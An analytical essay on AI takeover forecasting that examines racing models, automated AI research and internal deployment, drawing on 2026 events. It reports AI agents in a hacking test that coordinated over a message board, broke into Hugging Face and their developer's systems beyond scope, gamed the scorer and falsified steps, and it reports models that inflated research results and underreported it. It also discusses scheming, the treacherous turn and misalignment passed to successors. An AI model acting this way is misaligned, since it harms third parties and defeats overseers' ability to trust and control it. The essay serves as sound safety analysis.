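*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that danger mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, whatever precautions the other teams took.

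A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The remaining quantity, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

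s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team gains by changing its safety level on its own, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The result is different when all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then needs to be only just safe enough, or rather unsafe enough, that the second team would have to take unreasonable risks to overtake it. If Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, its safety is

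s = Δ / e,

again up to a maximum of 1. Cutting the lead to a third therefore cuts the leader's safety to a third, unless it had lead to spare. This is the setting that Veld changed.

The paper also covers a case in which each team knows only its own capability. With e = 1 and µ = 2, its formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
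|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more information usually increase the risk here. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. When enmity and µ are both low, full information can be safer than partial information, though having no information is never more dangerous than either.

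The model therefore connected racing to visibility more than ten years ago, since rivals are among the outsiders who may learn about a project. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) developed the connection by arguing that publishing source code and research would probably tighten the race. In a tight race, a leader that needs six more months to install controls may have to give up its lead to get them. It may also be unable to stay ahead with a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. But Bostrom favoured openness about safety measures and goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans, so whether visibility helps depends on what is visible and to whom.

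The same model can show when racing is just competitive pressure under another name. If the teams know nothing, the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to e × n. With µ = 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 50% chance of disaster, and so do four teams with an enmity of 0.5, so a single number for competitive pressure is enough to predict the risk. But if the teams can see one another's capabilities, the risk is 67% for the two teams and 61% for the four. A forecaster would then need to know what kind of race it is, because the single number is no longer enough.

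This is a modest difference in a very simple model. The teams have no customers or investors, and the race happens all at once. The model also measures the lead in capability, which is hard to convert into months. By September in "AI 2027", OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a one-month lead at that pace would equal about four years of ordinary progress. Lifland similarly told AXRP that being two months ahead means much more during a fast takeoff. A leader who is only a few months ahead may therefore have room to be careful, provided it realises how large its lead is.

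### Pressure to release and pressure to withhold

In the 2021 texts, competitive pressure mainly explains why companies keep deploying AI despite accidents. In "AI 2027", competition often leads a company to hold its models back. OpenBrain keeps both Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house. It withholds Agent-2 partly because the model is dangerous, but mostly because it wants to focus on automating its own research and pull further ahead.

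OpenBrain holds models back while its lead is comfortable and releases them when rivals get close. It puts Agent-1 on sale after competitors' public models have caught up with its previous model. In July 2027 the trailing companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3.

In the variant, executives argue over whether to release their models. Some want more time to fix the models and would rather use scarce computing power for research than for customers. Others reply that without early revenue and investment they won't be able to pay for the next data centres. With rivals only a month behind, the executives who favour release win. Lifland likewise told AXRP that a closer race would probably shrink the gap between what a company has internally and what the public can see. In "AI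 2027", that gap is often at least a few months.

Racing can therefore make companies more or less secretive, depending on what they are racing for. A race to a capability gives them a reason to keep models for research, while a race for money gives them a reason to sell. A company can have both reasons at once, and which is stronger depends partly on the size of its lead and its need for capital.

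This looks like a new value of competitive pressure rather than a new variable. The older definition, an incentive to develop or deploy risky AI, already covers both kinds of behaviour. But a scenario writer who records only that the pressure is "high" leaves out its direction. Adding the direction is simpler than adding a variable, and it affects the other entries in the table, because a company that withholds its models is less visible and has more computing power to speed up its research.

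Ordinary competition has no final result, so a company that loses customers can win them back. In "AI 2027", however, the White House believes that losing to China would be catastrophic and permanent enough to justify plans for military strikes on Chinese data centres. Market pressure alone would not explain those plans.

### What the graded predictions show

"AI 2027" made many dated predictions, and its creators have checked the early ones. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the pace estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, the best score by mid-2025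 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%.

These grades mostly measure pace, and seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concern computing power. One qualitative grade bears directly on racing. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months rather than three to nine. In this respect the world looked more like Veld's variant than the original.

Lifland thinks he and his co-authors could have foreseen the close race. When they began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had started using large amounts of computing power earlier than the others. If they had predicted that computing power would not stay concentrated, he said, they should have predicted a close race. By the time they published, they suspected the race would be close, but changing the number of leading companies would have meant changing the whole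 story. His account suggests that the size of a lead has causes that forecasters can observe in advance, which would make racing a more useful variable. But if a close race brings models to market sooner, the long periods of secrecy in the plot of "AI 2027" also become less likely.

The grade for R&D automation has been less stable. In February, the grade put automation behind schedule. AI Futures Project said in a reply to a reader that this was arguably too harsh, because the original forecast had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. The two assessments used different measures, but the reversal is still large for a nine-month period.

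The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. At publication, 2027 was the team's most likely year for superhuman AI, though their medians were somewhat later. They moved their estimates later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the estimates slightly earlier again in August. By November all the forecasters expected an AI that outperforms human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now inferred.

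None of these revisions required a different set of variables. Events moving at 65% of the expected pace can still lead to the same committee vote a year or two late, and Veld expected many of his scenario's dynamics to work similarly in 2030 or 2035. So the accuracy of a scenario's dates is only weak evidence for or against its variables. A conditional prediction would be a better test, for example that companies with longer leads keep their models private for longer. Anyone could check that against release dates and companies' later disclosures before any takeover happened.

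### Racing on the three tests

Racing passes the description test because competitive pressure is an incentive and racing is a response to it. The two endings of "AI 2027" start from the same incentive and differ in whether OpenBrain keeps racing. In the variant, Elaris faces the same competitive pressure as its rivals but temporarily gives up a more powerful reasoning method because it would make the model harder to monitor. By contrast, the choice between releasing and withholding models requires only a more detailed description of competitive pressure.

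Racing partly passes the prediction test. Knowing only that there is a race adds nothing here, because everyone is racing in both scenarios. The size of the lead, and whether the leader uses it to slow down, do change the estimated risk, according to both the 2013 model and the forecasters who wrote the stories. But the stories are evidence of what their writers believe, and the model leaves out the market. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A closer race leaves less room for safety, but it also leads to earlier releases, which may alert the public. If these two effects were about equal, knowing the lead would hardly change the estimate.

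The intervention test gives the clearest result. "Reduce competitive pressure" is vague advice, whereas Armstrong and colleagues could recommend merging teams, building trust between them and favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. A finish line also gives rivals something specific to negotiate about. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed an international deal and a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so that several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In November Lifland and colleagues went further, calling for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing, before such an agreement.

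Verification lets rivals see more of one another's work, which usually makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous in the 2013 model. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can also damage trust and make an agreement harder to reach. A policy aimed only at more visibility or only at less pressure would miss this problem, so governments would have to decide what rivals may learn before a deal and what they must show one another after it.

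## Automated AI research: the acceleration measured in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how well each generation of its models predicts text, information that AI companies usually keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use the same measure to set common limits on training. The measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a later analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

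The acceleration measured in 2026 looks like the start of a takeoff. The year's events are a useful check on whether forecasters can learn anything from R&D automation that they can't learn from takeoff speed, because there are now rough measurements of both.

### What OpenAI measured

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

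loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss close to 0.69, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and colleagues plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability the models gave the correct token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

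The steeper line covers only about nine months of releases from one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. The newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible.

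A more serious limit is that loss covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. If the two scales are the same, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about a year and a half of progress, and none of it appears in the loss record.

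Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss is far from a sevenfold acceleration in AI. Much of the contrast with the earlier period exists because loss did not capture the progress made then.

The two kinds of measure also give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI had already found a break in 2024, with capability rising two to three times faster among reasoning models than among others. Anyone tracking only takeoff speed would first have to choose which kind of measure to use.

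### Why loss began to fall faster

Suppose this person chose loss. By late November they would have known that OpenAI's pretraining had sped up, and they might reasonably have moved their forecasts earlier. They still could not have told whether the speedup would last, because that depends on its cause.

Within hours of METR's analysis, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offered an unexciting explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with spare computing power to use. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that the explanation is right, but considers it the leading hypothesis.

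By a rough calculation, a backlog could explain much of the measured acceleration. Four years at 0.022 and nine months at 0.156 give a total fall of about 0.2. Spread evenly over the whole period, that is 0.043 a year, only about twice the earlier rate. If gw is right, the sevenfold figure mostly reflects when OpenAI released its improvements rather than how quickly its researchers found them.

Changes in capability scores are also hard to explain. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training for reasoning. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. People attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, when agents were still poor.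 Anthropic may simply have started using the same training technique.

More computing power and better data can also speed up AI progress without any automation. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. To measure the effect of data, Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Better data cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the proportions may differ at the frontier.

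These causes imply different futures. A backlog runs out, and growth in computing power depends on money, chips and electricity. Automated research might speed itself up, because each improvement produces a better researcher.

### From Good to Davidson

In 1965 Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote that sentence and reject the "unquestionably", because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, or research may have to wait for something that intelligence can't supply.

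Good's version also did not allow for partial automation. K. Eric Drexler added it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which centred its account of advanced AI on R&D automation. He expected many specialised AI services to take over AI research task by task, without any single machine rewriting itself. Automation could then be 10% or 60% complete, and it could advance a long way without producing an agent with its own goals.

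Tom Davidson's compute-centred takeoff model quantified this in 2023. In the model, AI can do a growing fraction of economically valuable cognitive tasks as training runs get larger and software improves. Some of those tasks are research on chips and software, so AI progress contributes to further progress. Davidson measured takeoff speed as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. That time depends partly on automation, but also on spending on computing power, hardware progress and how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The model therefore formalised the distinction in Sotala's 2018 table between a fast takeoff and its cause.

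Everyday usage has blurred the distinction. Two of the economists behind the 2026 paper complain in a note for METR (2026) that "recursive self-improvement" has several meanings. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for research with no human involvement. This is the jingle fallacy, since one name covers both a share of research and a speed. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power.

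### When automation speeds itself up

A simple version of the feedback model shows why automation doesn't determine the speed of progress. In this version, AI does all the research and computing power is fixed. The variable r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input (all the research ever done).

If r is 1, doubling the quality of the software takes a doubling of all past research. In general, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of quality, so each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is also the researcher. Once its quality has doubled, it does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

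2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months |
| 1 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months |

AI does all the research in every row, but progress speeds up in the top row and slows down in the bottom one. A forecaster who knows that AI research is fully automated therefore still can't tell whether the takeoff will be fast. The first doubling could also take six years instead of six months.

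Estimates of r are rough. Cunningham and colleagues show that under steady growth, r equals the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year. Tripling efficiency means that a given level of capability needs a third as much computing power as the year before, while research effort consists mainly of staff and computing power for experiments. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary.

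Small changes in the inputs move r off the boundary. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that include 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at frontier scale and tenfold for all stages of training together. Assuming research effort still triples each year, the lower figure gives an r of about 0.8 and the higher one an r of about 2.1. Research effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running its coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has more than tripled, the same gain in efficiency implies a lower r.

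AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the strength of the feedback depends on how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. On Epoch AI's capability index, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. If r is 1, the feedback sustains itself when each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

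This conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, and the estimated 9% would already exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very rough, and the METR note doesn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The assumption of fixed computing power may also overstate how much automation speeds up research, because AI researchers that think twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to finish. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power, using data from four laboratories for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

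Even a real acceleration could be short or narrow. Low-level code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast, however good AI is at optimising it. AI may also get much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at everything else. A laboratory would then seem to be in a fast takeoff while the outside economy hardly changed. This matters a lot in a takeover scenario, because an AI that can improve algorithms but can't persuade people or run factories has fewer ways to take control.

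### How much of the research AI does

The companies' own figures don't agree very well. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The RAND report's threshold is the automation of more than half of AI research. If the two measures are comparable, Anthropic got about halfway to that threshold in six months.

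In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* by the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models, or he may have meant only that AI helps to build AI. Without a figure for how much recursive self-improvement contributed, it is hard to tell whether the two statements conflict.

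AI can do a large share of research work and still speed research up only a little. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to take over about 86% of the work to make research seven times faster. This calculation is crude, because AI can also help with work that people lead, but it suggests that automation on the scale Anthropic reports can't explain most of a sevenfold change.

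The timing also makes automation an unlikely cause. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February, when Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research. Unless OpenAI was far ahead of Anthropic in automation, something else must have started the acceleration. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't regard the 2026 fall as that burst. AI may still have helped to keep loss falling later in the year.

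Other measures give higher or lower figures depending on what they count. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, in a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, which is far less than eight times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can clear the low branches and leave the high ones to people, so counting the improvements that come from AI may overstate its contribution. Another problem is deciding what AI research as a whole includes. Epoch AI has made a first attempt by listing more than sixty research tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

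Direct tests suggest that AI is much better at the engineering in AI research than at coming up with ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way to train a model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% when adjusted for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

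Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training also failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was still difficult. In the separate study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

These results cover models from around the middle of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger ones since. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The results also help reconcile the companies' figures. An AI that does most of the coding but comes up with few of the ideas would do a large share of the work, yet accelerate research much less than that share suggests.

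### Successors that inherit the problem

Besides speeding up AI progress, R&D automation changes who builds the next AI system. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers the danger that a misaligned AI working on AI research passes its misalignment to the systems it helps build. Something similar happens in "AI 2027".

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, assumes that a developer uses a highly capable system for AI research and that the system is inclined to scheme, which means taking covert actions towards goals its developer doesn't share. The system doesn't have to be perfect or undetectable. The developer doesn't have to be reckless, because a scheming system hides its intentions and the developer may use it without knowing that it schemes.

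The danger doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. In the bottom row of the table above, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet AI still does all the research. If it is misaligned, it has a chance to influence every successor, for example by writing the training data or the tests. A takeoff driven by computing power could be much faster, but if people designed the training, no earlier AI would have that chance.

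Suppose a misaligned system has a 10% chance in each generation (an invented figure) of getting a harmful change past its reviewers. Over five generations, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, whether those generations take five months or five years. Speed still matters, because hurried reviewers probably miss more. But this particular risk is zero at any speed if people do the research.

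The origin of misalignment already partly covers this, since "an earlier AI" can be added as a possible origin of the successor's misalignment. It doesn't explain how the first system became misaligned, which could still be through outer or inner misalignment, and two scenarios can share that explanation but differ in who runs the research. If people run it, they may find the flaw and train a replacement without it, but a flawed system running the research can interfere with the repair. Hackability, the 2021 follow-up's term for how well piecemeal fixes work, would then depend partly on how much of the fixing developers leave to AI.

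Apollo Research describes how this could happen, but not how often it would. Owen and Bye's test provides weak evidence. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reran nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better, and both recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye can't say how far this was intentional, and nothing in the test suggests a plan to shape later models. The test does show that AI models doing research can already produce misleading results that people have to check by hand.

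### Three verdicts

R&D automation already passed the description test against takeoff speed. It also passes against all four older variables together, because two scenarios can have the same values for all four while people do the research in one and AI does it in the other.

The result of the prediction test depends on what the predictor already knows. A reader of a finished scenario knows the speed of the whole takeoff, so learning that automation caused it adds little about speed. It can still change the estimated risk of takeover, because automation gives misalignment a way to spread to successor systems. A forecaster in 2026 knows only the speed so far. AI's share of research also helps them predict future speed, but only when combined with an estimate of r, and current estimates fall on both sides of the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. On the evidence from 2026, R&D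 automation passes the test mainly because misalignment could spread to successors. Its value as an early warning of speed is plausible but unproven.

Forecasters can also give R&D automation too much credit. As the ice cream example showed, a redundant variable can seem informative when the older variable is hard to measure. Loss and capability scores give different dates for when progress sped up, so if a forecaster uses either one to measure takeoff speed, R&D automation may seem to add information that a better measure of speed would already contain.

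Automated AI research passes the intervention test most clearly. Pachocki wants to control speed with limits based partly on loss, because loss could serve as a benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation". Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the aim must be to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods.

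Concern about R&D automation suggests different measures from a loss limit. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they split research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Apollo Research's threat map points to human checks on what an AI contributes to its successor's training. A loss limit wouldn't require any of this, so a company could stay below it while one model trained the next with nobody checking its work.

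## Internal deployment: the OpenAI agent incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was running internally to test their hacking skills. The agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and then into OpenAI's own research computers. If internal deployment is just another name for low visibility, all we should learn from the agents running in-house is how little outsiders could see. The two break-ins help test this because an outside company noticed the first, while the public knows of the second only because OpenAI disclosed it.

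### What the agents did

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day in August as METR's report.

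The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

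Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for each other on an internal service they all used. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

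The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it, but the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check on whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system judged that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scoring, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI wasn't running the second check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

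The attack matters for takeover scenarios, though it was far from a plan to take over the world, because many agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and carried on anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

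### Who found out first

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. According to Cyber Daily, it said the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that its industry had been forecasting. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their own agents until July 20, so for a week Hugging Face knew more about the attack than OpenAI did.

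The second break-in led OpenAI to the connection. On July 19, an alarm went off as agents were gaining administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI, agents in one run took full control of a machine and moved through the connected systems. In a separate run that day, copies of a different internal model regained access to a shared service using material that earlier agents had left behind.

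Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed this. The company described it at a security conference in August, along with earlier breaches covered in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). METR couldn't check OpenAI's account of July 19, because OpenAI had ended the period under investigation on July 13.

Visibility therefore explains much of what the public knows, but less about why the break-ins happened, because people inside OpenAI had missed several warnings. One team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On June 27, an alert led staff to agents using the board during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on July 4, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board. But the leaders of that response didn't know how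 significant the board was, and the tests resumed on July 7. An outside inspector might have asked better questions, but people at OpenAI already had the information.

### Whether a test counts as deployment

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies the term "internal deployment" to systems that only their developer can use. The paper covers highly advanced, general-purpose systems and focuses mainly on the dangers of misaligned AI shaping its successors, as in the previous section, and of a company gathering enormous power before anyone outside notices.

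*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) splits internal deployment into three parts. "Differential configuration" means staff use a system with different safeguards and permissions from the ones customers get. "Privileged access" means the system can reach the company's internal resources, such as code and research computers. "High-stakes applications" are uses such as AI research, where the results shape later systems.

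The July tests clearly had a different configuration. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Its monitors, which read agents' reasoning, covered a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents but weren't running on the tests. The agents also had some privileged access through a shared internal service, which they used to reach much more than OpenAI intended. High-stakes applications played little part, since the agents were being tested and weren't building their successors.

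METR's first question was whether the models were "internally deployed, or used only for testing". It could establish only that the main one was a research model not meant for release, because OpenAI removed details of the model's training and use. But OpenAI says a small number of staff used it for internal research. That probably counts as internal deployment under Apollo Research's definition. The copies that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify, because nobody was relying on their work.

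One reason to count the agents being tested as internally deployed is that they could do most of what a working agent can. They had tools and shared services, and some ran for days. But if testing counts as deployment, training may too, since agents were also acting on OpenAI's computers during training, when the first message board appeared in May. Every model would then be internally deployed from early in its development, and the variable would not distinguish one model from another.

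GPT-5.6 Sol causes the opposite problem because it is a public product, so it is not available "only" within OpenAI. The version in these tests, however, lacked safeguards that customers' versions have. It makes more sense to classify a particular use of a model than the model itself. Even then, the July tests are a borderline case, though two of the three parts of internal deployment are plainly present.

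Similar failures occurred in a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rather than by the models' developers. The test began on July 25, and the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. A definition of internal deployment limited to a developer's own use of its models would leave out such cases.

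### The strongest version of visibility

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers good support for the view that internal deployment is an old idea. Bostrom considered whether governments would notice a project that was close to superintelligence. He thought that a project needing little equipment could be hard to find, and that ordinary software development could serve as cover for it.

He also thought the AI might hide things from its developers, by under-reporting its progress and failing difficult tests on purpose, so as not to alarm anyone before it was strong enough to act. It would cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once they could no longer stop it, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Watching the AI's inner workings might not help, because a clever enough system would expect to be watched.

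With both ideas included, visibility covers what anyone can find out about an AI system, not just what outsiders can learn about a project. This broader definition fits the July incidents better, since OpenAI's leaders didn't know what their agents were doing. But it was broadened after the fact, and redefining older variables this way can easily make any newer variable fail the description test.

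The fit is still poor. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined expressed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified steps. But whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. OpenAI likewise reported "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but didn't answer when the reporters Satter and Seetharaman asked whether that meant there had been some.

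METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and its summaries were sometimes too charitable to the agents. METR found no case of the model lying, but could not rule that out. On the evidence available, people missed the attack because no monitor was watching for it, so the agents didn't need to be good at hiding.

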